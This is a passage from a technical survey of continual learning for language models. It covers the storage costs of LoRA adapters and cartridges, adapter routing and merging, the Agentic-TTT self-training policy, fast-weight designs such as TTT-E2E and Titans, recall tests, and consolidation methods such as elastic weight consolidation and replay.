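which fits on an ordinary solid-state drive. The base model's 284 billion weights would take up 568 gigabytes at the same precision. Giving each document its own full copy of the model would take 5.7 million gigabytes. The server needs fast memory only for the base model and the adapters in use at that moment, and the rest can stay on disk.

An adapter is roughly 1,600 times larger than its document, though, if the document is 4,000 tokens, or about 16 kilobytes of plain text. A company with ten million emails would need 254 terabytes for adapters, and nobody will ever ask about most of those emails. It would make more sense to train adapters only for documents people use often.

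Cartridges are larger still. One with 2,048 keys and values per layer takes up about 268 megabytes for Llama 8B, so 10,000 of them would need 2.7 terabytes. But each one stands in for a document of 100,000 tokens or more, so it uses less storage per page than a microfitting adapter.

A library of separate modules is also easy to manage. Caccia and colleagues point out that a company can limit each module to staff who may read its document, and can remove a document's knowledge by deleting its module. Microfitting complicates this a little because the ten documents in a batch share training updates, so one document's adapter may carry traces of the other nine. A company should probably not train confidential documents in the same batch as public ones.

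### What isolation gives up

When tasks share weights, learning one can improve another. Isolating each specialist's weights prevents forgetting, but it also prevents this improvement. If a company changes its limit for hotel bills and thirty documents repeat the old limit, retraining the adapter for the main policy document leaves the adapters for the other twenty-nine unchanged. The system needs a record of which specialists depend on which facts, and none of these papers describes one.

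Most of the designs restore some sharing between tasks, but mainly in one direction. Progressive networks, PackNet and HOUDINI all let a new task use what the system learned on older tasks, but they freeze the older tasks' weights, so those tasks can't benefit from newer ones. If the system trains a specialist badly early on, that specialist stays bad until someone retrains it.

Zhang and colleagues compared GoD-MoE with PMoE, a rival method that mixes some old training data into each new task. PMoE's scores on earlier tasks rose by 12.2 points on average as it went on learning, while GoD-MoE's fell by 3.6. However, PMoE had a lot of room to improve because it had learned the tasks poorly to begin with, averaging only about 39 just after training on each one. It still finished behind GoD-MoE, at 51.1 against 55.7. In this comparison, it was better to learn each task well once and then mostly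 protect it.

Putting the shared knowledge in a separate part is probably the most practical compromise. The knowledge extractor is one adapter that learns the general skill, while each module holds the facts of one document. Improving the extractor improves the answers about every document. But its weights are shared, so continuing to train it on new kinds of question can make it forget the old ones.

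Isolation also depends on the base model staying the same. Replacing that model makes the library obsolete, except for any adapters that a method like PorTAL can transfer. Ryan and colleagues propose refitting the hypernetwork to the new model and then retraining all the adapters. They mention internal demonstrations of the transfer but give no results.

Retraining is manageable for small adapters. Ryan and colleagues trained a batch of ten documents in 16.8 minutes on a workstation with two graphics processors. At that rate, 10,000 documents would take about 280 hours, or nearly twelve days, in addition to refitting the hypernetwork. Cartridges would take much longer. At half an hour each on a server with eight H100s, 10,000 of them would take about 5,000 hours, or seven months, and the company might well have changed its base model again by then.

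Retraining also requires the original training data. Companies normally keep their documents, but a specialist that learned from a user's corrections over several months is much harder to retrain if nobody saved the conversations. A company that builds such a library should keep the training data along with the adapters, even though this gives up some of the privacy that storing only weights might seem to offer.

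The new base model may also answer many of the questions correctly with no adapter. Microfitting's gains are relative to one model with thinking switched off, and a better model might not make some of the errors that the adapters correct. So before the twelve-day retraining, it makes sense to test the new model on a sample of documents, with and without new adapters, and then rebuild only the part of the library that still improves the answers.

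## Choosing whether to answer, reuse or train

For each request, a system with a library of specialists can answer with the base model, load one stored specialist, combine several, or train a new one. The right choice depends on whether the base model would answer correctly without help, which the system doesn't know when the request arrives. The system may also have many specialists to choose from. In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) counted over 2,300 public adapters for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 alone.

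### Routing by similarity

The simplest router compares the request with the data behind each specialist. As in Text-to-LoRA, a text model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The router averages the embeddings of some of specialist i's examples to get eᵢ, and compares this with the request's embedding eₓ:

sᵢ = (eₓ · eᵢ) / (‖eₓ‖ ‖eᵢ‖)

If embeddings had only two numbers, a request at (3, 4) would have a similarity of 0.96 to a specialist at (4, 3) and 0 to one at (4, −3). The router loads the specialist with the highest similarity.

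People often publish adapters without the training data, so there may be nothing to compare a request with. LORAUTER, by Dhasade and colleagues, compares the request with known tasks instead. It starts with a list of tasks that have up to 200 solved examples each, tests the adapters on every task in advance, and records which one scores best on each. To save time, it drops weak adapters after a few examples. When a request arrives, it finds the three most similar tasks and loads the adapters recorded for them.

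In a test with 48 tasks and one adapter trained for each, LORAUTER reached 101.2% of the matching adapter's score. When the researchers removed the matching adapter and its task, it still reached 88.4%, compared with 83.2% for LoRARetriever, an earlier router. They then replaced the library with 1,567 public adapters of unknown origin, and the score fell only to 85.7%. So a router can find useful adapters in a large and messy collection. But these percentages are relative to a matching adapter, so they don't show how much the chosen adapters improved on the base model.

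A router that learns from examples has a further problem, because it can forget old tasks as the library grows. Tong, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Analytic Subspace Routing*, avoid this with a router whose best weights have an exact formula:

W = (Σ hᵀh + λI)⁻¹ (Σ hᵀY)

Here h holds numbers computed from the base model's lower layers for a batch of examples, Y holds the correct task labels, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. Both sums run over all the examples so far. The system can store the sums, add the new task's terms and discard the old examples, just as anyone can update an average from the total and the count. The resulting router is the same as one trained on every task at once. It can still confuse two tasks with similar requests, and it always picks one of the known adapters, even for a request that fits none of them.

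Other systems use several specialists at once and learn how strongly to apply each. The usual method, softmax, makes the strengths add up to 1, so any training that raises a new specialist's share lowers the others. Two specialists with scores of 0 get 50% each. If training raises the new one's score to 2, the old one's share falls to 12%, even though its score hasn't changed. *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (Siddika, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) gives each specialist an independent gate, so the old one would stay at 50%. In tests on a sequence of eight tasks, this design's scores on earlier tasks fell by 1.3 to 2.2 points on average, compared with 4.6 to 6.3 for the strongest competing method. Other parts of the design also protect old tasks, so the gates probably account for only some of the difference.

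### Merging several adapters

When no adapter fits a request exactly, the system can add several together in proportion to their relevance:

W = W₀ + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + …

The merging weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. For tasks without a matching adapter, LORAUTER scored 88.4% with three adapters weighted by similarity and 81.8% with only the best one. Weighting by similarity didn't always help, since the same three adapters scored 89.9% with equal weights.

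LoRAHub, an older method, merges the thin matrices separately and multiplies them afterwards. With two adapters at equal weight, this gives

(½B₁ + ½B₂)(½A₁ + ½A₂) = ¼B₁A₁ + ¼B₂A₂ + ¼B₁A₂ + ¼B₂A₁

The last two terms combine one adapter's B matrix with the other's A matrix, and nobody trained those matrices to work together. LoRAHub also needs labelled examples to find merging weights. In the tests described in *LoRAWeaver* (2026), LoRAHub fits these weights on 20 examples from the matching adapter's task, so it can't be used when the library has no such adapter.

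Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *Local Mixtures of Experts*, use merging as a cheap substitute for test-time training. The test-time training they want to replace searches a large collection of text for the 100 passages most similar to the prompt, and takes one gradient step on each. Their own method does the training in advance. It sorts the collection into 100 clusters, trains an adapter on each cluster, and stores the cluster's average embedding φₖ. For a prompt with embedding φ*, each adapter's initial share is

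pₖ = exp(φₖ · φ* / β) / Σ exp(φⱼ · φ* / β), summed over all clusters j

The system subtracts a small threshold from every share, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose three clusters have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 to the prompt, β is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.01. The initial shares are 73%, 27% and 0.2%. After the subtraction and rescaling, the first cluster's adapter makes up 74% of the merged adapter and the second's makes up 26%, so the system does not need to load the third.

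These are the perplexities on new text from the same two collections, where lower is better:

| Method | Llama 1B, Wikipedia | Llama 1B, Python code | Qwen 1.5B, Wikipedia | Qwen 1.5B, Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.67 | 2.61 | 8.57 | 2.34 |
| One model trained on the whole collection | 7.85 | 2.58 | 7.70 | 2.32 |
| Ten merged adapters | 7.51 | 2.49 | 7.08 | 2.29 |
| Test-time training | 7.56 | 2.44 | 7.23 | 2.18 |

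Merging did slightly better than test-time training on Wikipedia, perhaps because each adapter had trained on thousands of passages, while test-time training used 100. It did worse on Python code, achieving about 70% of test-time training's improvement with Llama and about 30% with Qwen.

Merging is much faster, however. Selecting, loading and merging ten adapters takes about 115 milliseconds, while 100 gradient steps take about 15 seconds. For many uses, the time saved would be worth a somewhat smaller gain.

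The choice of merging weights mattered more here than it did for LORAUTER. When Bertolissi and colleagues gave the selected adapters equal weights, merging several did no better on Wikipedia than using one. On MMLU, the broad knowledge test, the method raised accuracy only from 48.1% to 49.0%, so a large drop in perplexity evidently doesn't guarantee many more right answers.

### When an adapter is worse than none

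Loading the wrong adapter can make answers worse than those of the base model. Lee, Das and colleagues (*LoRA on the Go*, 2025) trained 260 adapters for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and tested several ways of choosing among them. Their own router attaches all 260, runs the request through the model once, and measures the size of each adapter's output in the last layer. It treats a large output as a sign of relevance and merges the 20 adapters with the largest outputs.

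With only the top adapter loaded, the average score on a group of reasoning tasks rose from 27.3 to 43.3, but the scores fell from 24.5 to 23.3 for translation and from 46.4 to 40.7 for turning data records into sentences. Merging 20 adapters raised both of those scores above the base model's. But on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the base model scored 31.0%, the merged adapters 16.3% and LoRARetriever 7.5%. An adapter can change the model's output a lot without improving it, so the size of the change doesn't reliably show whether the adapter helps.

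Conflicting adapters can do even more damage. On the translation tasks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.4 without adapters and about 26 with three of the merging methods, but only 5.5 with LoRAHub. The untrained B₁A₂ terms may explain part of this drop, but they can't explain all of it, because LoRAHub lowered Llama's translation score by less than one point.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) isolates the effect of bad content in an adapter. In experiments on AI agents, an adapter trained on records of completed tasks raised a 4-billion-weight model's score on new tasks by 0.126. A placebo adapter was trained with the same recipe on the same records, but with the outputs shuffled between tasks. With the placebo, the model scored 0.227 below the base model, and the agent took 52 to 65 rounds per task instead of 19.

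So a system needs to be able to run without loading any adapter. Most of these routers always load at least one, and none of them can train a new specialist when the library has nothing suitable.

### A model that learns when to train

Agentic-TTT, by Lu and Kankanhalli at the National University of Singapore, puts all of these choices under one learned policy. The policy is the base model with an adapter of its own, trained only to make these decisions. It sees the request, up to eight relevant entries from the library, and what it has already done for this request. It writes out its reasoning and then picks one of four actions:

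- Assign: file the request, with any examples or text it contains, in a pool of similar requests.
- Adapt: run a chosen training method on a pool and store the result as a LoRA adapter.
- Load: attach an adapter that the library already has.
- Generate: write the final answer, with or without the loaded adapter, and finish.

The policy gets at most six turns and one successful training run per request. It can choose among five training methods: SEAL's study notes, TTRL's majority votes, TLM's text prediction, leave-one-out practice on worked examples, and PoT. PoT drafts solutions, gets feedback from test programs or from agreement between drafts, and trains on that feedback before drafting again. For the final answer, the system switches off the policy's own adapter and shows the model only the original request.

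The pools and adapters stay in place for later requests, so what the policy does now changes its options later. Training rewards the policy for improving on the frozen model, minus a price for computing:

R = (U − U₀) − λ(C − C₀)

U is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the penalty for computation, and U₀ and C₀ are the same quantities when the frozen model answers directly. In the main experiment, each successful training run adds 0.1 to C. If training turns a wrong answer into a right one, the reward is 0.9. If the frozen model would have been right anyway, the reward is −0.1, and if training makes a right answer wrong, it is −1.1. A training run therefore has a positive expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Each invalid action, such as loading an adapter that doesn't exist, also subtracts 0.075 from the reward,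 up to a total of 0.3.

An untrained model almost never produces a valid sequence of actions, so reinforcement learning would have little to reward at the start. Lu and Kankanhalli therefore begin with imitation. Hand-written rules propose a sequence of actions for each training request, and the researchers keep it only if tests confirm that it helps. They then give the model a hint that includes the next action and the reason for it. The model writes its own reasoning, and the system keeps the turn if the model picked the right action. The researchers then delete the hints and fine-tune the model on 2,072 such turns, weighting the action four times as heavily as the reasoning.

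Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on a stream of 187 requests. For each request, the policy makes eight separate attempts from the same state of the library, and training favours the attempts with above-average rewards. If two attempts earn 0.9 and six earn 0, the average is 0.225, so the successful ones count as +0.675 and the others as −0.225. The system then discards all eight attempts and updates the library with the rule-based sequence, to keep the library in a sensible state for later requests.

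### One question through the loop

Suppose a multiple-choice question about dentistry arrives after 15 similar ones. The policy filed each of those in a pool named "mcq-medical-4opt" and answered it with the frozen model, because TTRL needs at least 16 questions to start. The pool's library entry lists 15 questions and no adapter yet.

The policy first assigns the new question to the pool, which brings the total to 16. If it tried to train before doing this, the system would reject the request, and the policy would lose a turn and 0.075 of its reward. On its next turn, the policy chooses to adapt with TTRL and specifies voting over multiple-choice letters. The system trains an adapter on all 16 questions and loads it. The policy then generates the answer with the adapter. If this answer is right and the frozen model's would have been wrong, the reward is 0.9.

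When the next dentistry question arrives, the policy can add it to the dentistry pool, load the finished adapter and answer without further training. After 16 more questions, it may train again. If it does, the system starts from the old adapter, mixes up to eight old questions in with the new ones, and replaces the old adapter with the result. Each pool has only one adapter, so some forgetting is possible within a pool, but the base model and the other adapters stay the same.

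### Results on a mixed stream

The test used Qwen2.5-7B and a stream of 176 new questions in eight subjects, starting from an empty library. These are the overall scores, with four of the subjects:

| Method | Overall | Maths | Code | Passages | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.256 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Policy instructions without policy training | 0.271 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
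| Method chosen by similarity | 0.347 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Always TLM | 0.260 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Always SEAL | 0.248 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Always TTRL | 0.335 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Agentic-TTT, imitation only | 0.375 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Agentic-TTT | 0.510 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Annotated decisions | 0.650 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

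The last row follows action sequences that the researchers worked out from tests of each method, which a system in real use couldn't do.

Using the same method for every task can do a lot of harm. Always using SEAL helped a lot with questions about passages, but it cut maths accuracy from 53% to 16% and code accuracy from 25% to almost zero. This is probably because a maths question contains few facts to remember, and ten rounds of training on study notes about it can easily disrupt the model's ability to solve it.

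Agentic-TTT beat the frozen model in all eight subjects. Over three runs, it corrected 141 wrong answers and made 7 right ones wrong. It answered 100 questions with adapters from its library, which it had built for earlier requests. These adapters corrected 61 answers and made one right answer wrong.

The learned policy did far worse than always using TLM on questions about long documents, though there were only ten of these. It also used all six turns on about 13% of requests.

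Much of the gain seems to come from matching the training method to the kind of task. Across all eight subjects, a rule that picked the best of SEAL, TTRL and TLM for each subject would have scored about 0.44. That rule needs hindsight, but it would achieve roughly three-quarters of Agentic-TTT's gain without any decisions about individual questions. An engineer who knows which kinds of request to expect could probably get a fair share of the gain with hand-written rules.

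### Computing, new subjects and other models

Lu and Kankanhalli also trained policies with different penalties on compute. A training method that uses c times as much compute as a direct answer receives a penalty of λ log₁₀(1 + c). With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 for a method that uses 999 times as much compute as a direct answer, and only about 0.4 for a method that uses ten times as much as that.

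As λ, the penalty on computing, rose from 0 to 0.4, the share of questions that the policy answered directly rose from 11.8% to 39.8%, and computing for training fell by 35.5%. With λ at 0.1 or 0.2, the policy used about 30% less computing than with no penalty and scored higher on average. Without the penalty, it apparently trained too often, including when training didn't help. Most of the saving came from fewer runs of TTRL, a compute-intensive method, which fell from about 21 to 12.

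The policy also worked on subjects missing from its training. One version, trained only on code, general reasoning and logic games, made its largest gain on grid puzzles. Another version, trained on six subjects, did better on both kinds of document question than versions trained on three, even though it had seen neither kind in training. This suggests that the policy learns something general about which method suits which kind of material, but each subject had at most 30 test questions.

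With Qwen2.5-14B, a stronger model, the score rose from 0.432 to 0.621. Accuracy fell by about 4 points on logic games and 8 on medical questions, so the policy sometimes trained the model when it shouldn't have. Giving the 14B model the instructions without policy training lowered its score to 0.296, so a better model doesn't automatically make better decisions about its own training. Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 also improved, each by about 0.14 overall, but Llama got worse at maths and code, and GLM's score on long documents fell by 0.20.

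### Why ordinary use would look different

The main limit on these results is the choice of questions. Lu and Kankanhalli selected them so that about 65% had already shown a benefit from training, to test whether a policy can find and use such opportunities. They say the gains shouldn't be expected on ordinary workloads. In the full MATH-500 set, only 35 of the 500 problems met their standard for a large gain with PoT.

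Suppose training corrects the answers to those 35 problems and changes nothing else. Training on every problem would earn an average reward of 0.07 − 0.10 = −0.03, which is worse than never training. A perfect policy would train on only those 35 and raise accuracy by 7 points, which is useful but far from doubling the score. To do this, the policy would have to identify, before any training, the one problem in fourteen that training would help.

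The document questions also favour training. The system shows the passage or book once, lets the policy train on it, and then presents the questions without the text. This fairly tests whether an adapter can store a document, but the frozen model scores only 4% on passages because it has to answer without the text.

Reinforcement learning also scores each request separately. In the dentistry example, the reward for the sixteenth question subtracts the full penalty for the training run and ignores any help the adapter gives with later questions. The policy learns to collect questions for the future mostly by imitating the rules. It also trains on libraries that those rules built, whereas in real use it would work with a library affected by its own earlier mistakes.

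Finally, a system in use usually lacks the answer keys that the experiment used to measure whether training helped, so the policy has to rely on what worked for similar questions during its own training. If a new adapter makes answers worse and no user or test program catches the errors, the adapter stays in the library and the policy can keep loading it.

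## Updating the shared network while it is in use

Most of the systems described so far leave the base model frozen and put new learning in separate parts. A designer can also let the base model change. Some designs change some of its weights while it reads a text and restore them afterwards, while others change the weights permanently.

### Fast weights

Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so reading slows down as the text gets longer. Fast weights are a memory of fixed size. They are weights inside the network that gradient descent changes as new text arrives:

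W(t) = W(t−1) − η ∇ℓₜ(W(t−1))

W(t) denotes the fast weights after token t, and ℓₜ is a loss that the network can compute from the text itself. The other weights stay fixed during use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the 1980s, though the designs described here are all from 2024 or later.

In 2024 Yu Sun and colleagues, who had earlier applied test-time training to image classifiers, built a language-model layer that works this way. For each token, the layer computes a key k and a value v, as attention does. Instead of storing the pair, it trains a small network g to predict the value from the key:

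ℓₜ(W) = ‖g(kₜ; W) − vₜ‖²

To look something up, the layer feeds a query into g.

Suppose the fast weights are two numbers that start at (0, 0), g multiplies them by the two numbers in the key and adds the results, and the step size is 0.5. A pair with key (1, 0) and value 3 changes the weights to (3, 0). A second pair, with key (0, 1) and value 5, changes them to (3, 5), which holds both facts exactly. A third pair, with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 1, changes them to (0.12, 1.16). The memory now returns the right value for the third key but returns 0.12 instead of 3 for the first. This is catastrophic forgetting within a single document, and it happens because two numbers can't hold three unrelated facts.

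Titans, a Google design from the end of 2024, manages the limited space more carefully:

W(t) = (1 − αₜ) W(t−1) + S(t)
S(t) = βₜ S(t−1) − ηₜ ∇ℓₜ(W(t−1))

The gradient is large when a token is surprising, and S carries some of that surprise over to the next tokens because the text after an unexpected event often matters too. The factor 1 − αₜ shrinks the old weights a little so that stale information fades. The network computes new values of α, β and η for each token.

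### Preparing a network to be updated

Tandon and colleagues changed both the loss and the starting point. In their design, TTT-E2E, the fast weights train on the ordinary language-model task of predicting the next token, with one loss for the whole network instead of a separate key-and-value loss in each layer. Training before release then looks for starting weights W(0) that will work well after the updates:

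L(W(0)) = (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(W(t−1)), summed over the T tokens of a text

In ordinary training, the sum would contain ℓₜ(W(0)), the loss of a model that never changes. To lower the new sum, the training program has to calculate how changing the starting weights would affect every later update, which requires gradients of gradients.

The preparation makes a big difference. Tandon and colleagues first tried a transformer with no attention at all, which had access to only the current token. Updating it from an ordinary starting point barely improved its predictions, but when updated from a prepared starting point, it predicted short texts almost as well as a model with full attention.

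The full version updates its weights after every 1,000 tokens, because updating after every token is slow and unstable. Attention limited to the latest 8,000 tokens covers whatever the weights haven't learned from yet. The updates change only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays frozen to protect knowledge from pre-training. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers was too little for long texts, six was enough, and twelve did no better.

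With 3 billion weights, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times faster. Part of its lead in prediction doesn't come from learning during use, since it was already ahead on the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues attribute this early lead to its starting weights, which only have to suit the text immediately ahead because later updates will adapt them to the rest.

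Exact recall is a different matter. In one test, a model had to find a pass-key hidden in irrelevant text:

| Tokens in text | Full attention | 8,000-token window, no updates | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 7% | 6% |

An 8,000-token window covers half of a 16,000-token text and about 6% of a 128,000-token one. So TTT-E2E seems to have found the key only when it was inside the window, with no help from the fast weights. Tandon and colleagues accept this as a consequence of compression, which drops details that look irrelevant. Such a model might follow the plot of a long novel well but would be a bad choice for looking up a clause in a contract.

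The Titans paper reported that its model retrieved information better than rival models from texts of over two million tokens. Tandon and colleagues tested a related design that also trains on keys and values, and it found the pass-key only 1% of the time at 128,000 tokens. They didn't test Titans itself.

TTT-E2E also took 3.4 times as long to train as full attention on the 8,000-token texts that take up most of pre-training.

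### Adding fast weights to an existing model

Most of these designs need a network built for them from the start. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, avoid this by using weights that every standard language model already has. A feed-forward layer ends with a matrix that turns its internal activations into its output, and this matrix becomes the fast weights. Attention stays as it was. The model reads a chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens with the current matrix and then updates it:

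W(i) = W(i−1) + η VᵀZ

Z holds the layer's activations for the tokens in chunk i, and V holds the targets that the matrix should learn to produce from them. Earlier designs usually took the target from the current token, so the memory learned to reproduce that token. Feng and colleagues take it from the tokens that follow, which is more useful for predicting what comes next. For example, if a text contains "the gate code is 7431", the earlier targets mainly teach the layer to associate "is" with "is", while the new ones teach it to associate "is", in that context, with "7431".

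Unlike the rule in the two-number example, this one has no error term, so it adds the same amount whether or not the matrix already gives the right answer. This makes it fast, because a computer can calculate the additions for all the chunks in parallel and then sum them. But the rule can't detect when a fact is already stored or when a new fact contradicts an old one.

Feng and colleagues gave the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model about 35 billion tokens of further training, once with fast weights and once without. They tested both versions on RULER, a set of long-text tasks that includes finding hidden facts. Fast weights raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens, from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, and from 41.7% to 43.9% at 256,000, which is twice the length used in training. At 4,000 tokens they lowered it from 96.6% to 96.1%. The gain was largest at 64,000 tokens and half as large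 at the two longer lengths, although Feng and colleagues describe it as widening with length. At 64,000 tokens, fast weights also raised the score of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights by 2.1 points and that of Qwen3 with 14 billion by 2.7 points.

These gains are modest but fairly consistent, and they add to those from full attention, which can still look up exact details. The gains were much larger when Feng and colleagues trained 4-billion-weight models from scratch on short texts. The model with full attention improved from 6.6% to 20.0% at 16,000 tokens, though both scores are too low to be very useful.

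### What remains after the session

Almost none of this learning lasts beyond the text that caused it. Feng and colleagues reset the fast weights to their pre-trained values at the start of each document so that nothing carries over from the previous one. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) class this kind of test-time training as a form of in-context learning because the knowledge disappears with the context. They compare current language models to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the last few minutes but forms no new long-term memories.

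Their remedy is to give different parts of the network different speeds. A standard transformer has two extremes: attention takes in every token at once, and the feed-forward layers never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, replace each feed-forward layer with a chain of them. Layer ℓ in the chain adds up its gradients and changes its weights only once every C(ℓ) tokens:

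θ(ℓ) ← θ(ℓ) − Σ η ∇L(θ(ℓ); xₜ), summed over the last C(ℓ) tokens

For example, one layer might update every thousand tokens, the next every hundred thousand and a third every ten million. The first would adapt to the current document and soon lose what it learned, while the third would change only in response to patterns that recur. If the fast layer loses something important, a slower one may still retain it. In some versions, the slow layers also help set the fast layer's starting weights, which could restore what was lost.

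Hope, the model built on this idea, places such a chain after a modified Titans memory. The matrices that produce the keys, values and step sizes are fixed in ordinary Titans, but in Hope they are fast weights too, so the network also changes how it learns as it processes input.

Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models by using the models' trained feed-forward layers as the starting weights of the chain, then training them on another 15 billion tokens. They tested whether the converted models could keep learning new categories of text, such as the 77 kinds of question that customers ask a bank. The models were more accurate than in-context learning and the other continual-learning methods on all three data sets. This is encouraging, but sorting short messages into categories is a much narrower test than months of use. Whether Hope keeps anything between sessions also depends on the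 version, since one version resets each faster layer when that layer's stretch of text ends.

An operator could save the fast weights instead of resetting them, but it would need a separate copy for each user to keep one customer's data out of another's answers. In a 760-million-weight model, TTT-E2E has 88 million fast weights, which take up 176 megabytes at two bytes each. That is about seven times the size of a microfitting adapter, even though the adapter's base model is more than 100 times as large. The saved copies would in effect be another library of specialists, with the same storage and routing problems.

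### Lower loss without recall

Researchers mostly judge fast weights by how well the updated model predicts more of the same text. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that people cite these results as evidence that a model can remember what users tell it. Better predictions might only mean that the model has picked up the text's topic and vocabulary.

They tested this with invented access codes, which no model could have seen in training. They showed each of three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights) one sentence containing a code, took one gradient step on a LoRA adapter, removed the sentence and asked for the code. They asked in the original wording, in a different wording, and after a delay. The update lowered the loss on both the sentence and the correct answer in all three models, but none of them produced a single correct code.

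The two findings are compatible. In the smallest model, the loss on the answer fell by 0.674, which corresponds to about doubling a probability. If the right token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2% while a wrong token has 30%, the loss improves but the model still writes the wrong token.

A stronger update did make the model recall the code, but it impaired its other behaviour. The smallest model gave the right code 72.9% of the time when asked directly and 54.2% when the question was reworded, but the share of checks on unrelated behaviour that it passed fell from 97.9% to 9.7%.

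The one-step update also failed to handle corrections. When a second sentence replaced an old code with a new one, the model gave neither code in all 72 cases. With a plain text memory that overwrote the old entry, the answer contained only the corrected code in 68 cases and both codes in the other four. Notes weren't always reliable either. A simple keyword search found the right note every time in an easy test, but when Song and colleagues added misleading notes to a reworded test, the top result was wrong in all 48 cases.

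The experiment used small adapters and a single training step, so it doesn't prove that TTT-E2E, In-Place TTT or Hope would fail in the same way. SEAL trains for longer on several rewordings of a passage, and it did answer many later questions. The experiment does show that lower loss is not enough evidence of memory. Song and colleagues also reviewed 24 papers on test-time training and memory, and concluded that the work on fast weights, including TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT, supports claims about adapting to a text but not about remembering a user. They want researchers who claim memory to test later recall, reworded questions, corrections and damage to unrelated answers, and to compare the method with simply keeping notes.

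### Making changes last

Consolidation means moving what a system learned in use into its lasting weights. The classic methods add a term to the training loss to represent the old tasks.

One way is to penalise changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, trains on

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θ* holds the weights after the old tasks and Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on weight i. In the two-weight network from the first section, task A always has 0 as its second input, so F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0. After task A the weights are (1, 0). The loss for task B with the penalty is then (w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)², which reaches zero only at (1, −1), the setting that solves both tasks. So the penalty finds the solution that plain gradient descent missed.

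The method works less well in large networks. The estimate treats each weight separately, although abilities depend on many weights together. After enough tasks, almost every weight matters to something already learned, which leaves little room for new learning. However, the method adds little storage and works without keeping old examples, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Static Models*.

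The other way is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. It addresses forgetting most directly, because it puts the old tasks back in the loss, and it also solves the two-weight example. Replaying a little general text already works well in large pre-training runs, as the first section described. Hou and colleagues point out that OpenAI used a version of replay for InstructGPT, mixing some pre-training into the training on human feedback because the feedback alone made the model worse at other things. But replay requires keeping the old data, and a company that adapts another firm's open model usually doesn't have the original training text. Chen and colleagues also note that storing old examples raises privacy problems, which would be worse if those examples were users' conversations.

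Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits which weights can change. It needs a model with memory layers, which contain a very large table of entries and read only a few of them for each token. When new facts arrive, the method trains only the entries that the new text uses heavily but ordinary text rarely uses. These are safer to change than entries that almost every sentence uses, which probably serve general purposes.

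Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then measured how far its score fell on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge. The score fell by 89% after training all the weights, by 71% after training a LoRA adapter, and by only 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught the model the new facts equally well. The tests covered only factual questions, and a new skill may be harder to store in a few table entries than a fact.

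### Learning from the model's own answers

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training examples come from. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own attempts, with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by someone else. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the new and old models, measured on the new task.

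Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style X 30% of the time, correctly in style Y 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct styles, so the model might end at 75% X and 25% Y, keeping the original 3:1 ratio. Supervised training on examples that happen to use only style Y pushes the model to 100% Y. Both resulting models are always right, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.92 for the first and 2.30 for the second. The second model changed more, and a larger change is more likely to disturb the model's other behavior.

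Reinforcement learning isn't essential for limiting forgetting. In a small controlled experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed supervised examples that solved the task with the least possible change, and a network trained on them forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. On this account, forgetting depends on how far the network moves from the old model. It would therefore still be a problem if the new task required very different behaviour, because even the closest solution would be far from the old model.

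Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, which most documents and demonstrations don't provide. On-policy self-distillation doesn't need one. It uses the same model as teacher and student, but only the teacher has a worked demonstration in its prompt. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Doc-to-LoRA and the knowledge modules are also trained to imitate a model that has the document in its prompt, but self-distillation trains on text the student wrote, which keeps the updates close to what the model already does.

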